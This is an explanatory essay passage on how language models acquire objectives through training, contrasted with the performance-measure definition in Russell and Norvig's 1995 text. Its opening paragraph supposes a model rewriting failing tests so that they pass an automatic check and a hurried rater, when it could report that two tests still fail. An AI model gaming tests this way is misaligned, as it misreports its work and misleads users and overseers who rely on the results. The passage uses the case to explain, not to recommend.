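Suppose a user asks a language model to make a program pass its tests, and the model can't find the bug. It could rewrite the tests, which would satisfy an automatic check and perhaps a hurried rater, or it could admit that two tests still fail, as its developer's principles require. The choice depends on how much each standard counts, just as the taxi's route depended on the penalty for a crash. The taxi's designer could look up that penalty and change it, but nobody wrote down a corresponding number for the language model. How much each standard counts depends on how much of each kind of training the model received, how it generalised from that training, and what it absorbed from pretraining.

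After training, a language model gets its immediate goal from the user's request and usually receives no reward. Russell and Norvig's first edition partly covers this case. Its news-reading agent had to learn what each customer wanted, and an outside observer could similarly score a language model by how well it serves each user within its developer's principles.

The definition still works for judging a language model, provided somebody chooses the measure, but it no longer describes how the model acquires an objective. In the 1995 chapter, designers were expected to have a good idea of the measure before they wrote the program. The developers of a language model have many partial measures, which can conflict, and they test the model after training to find out what it has learned from them.
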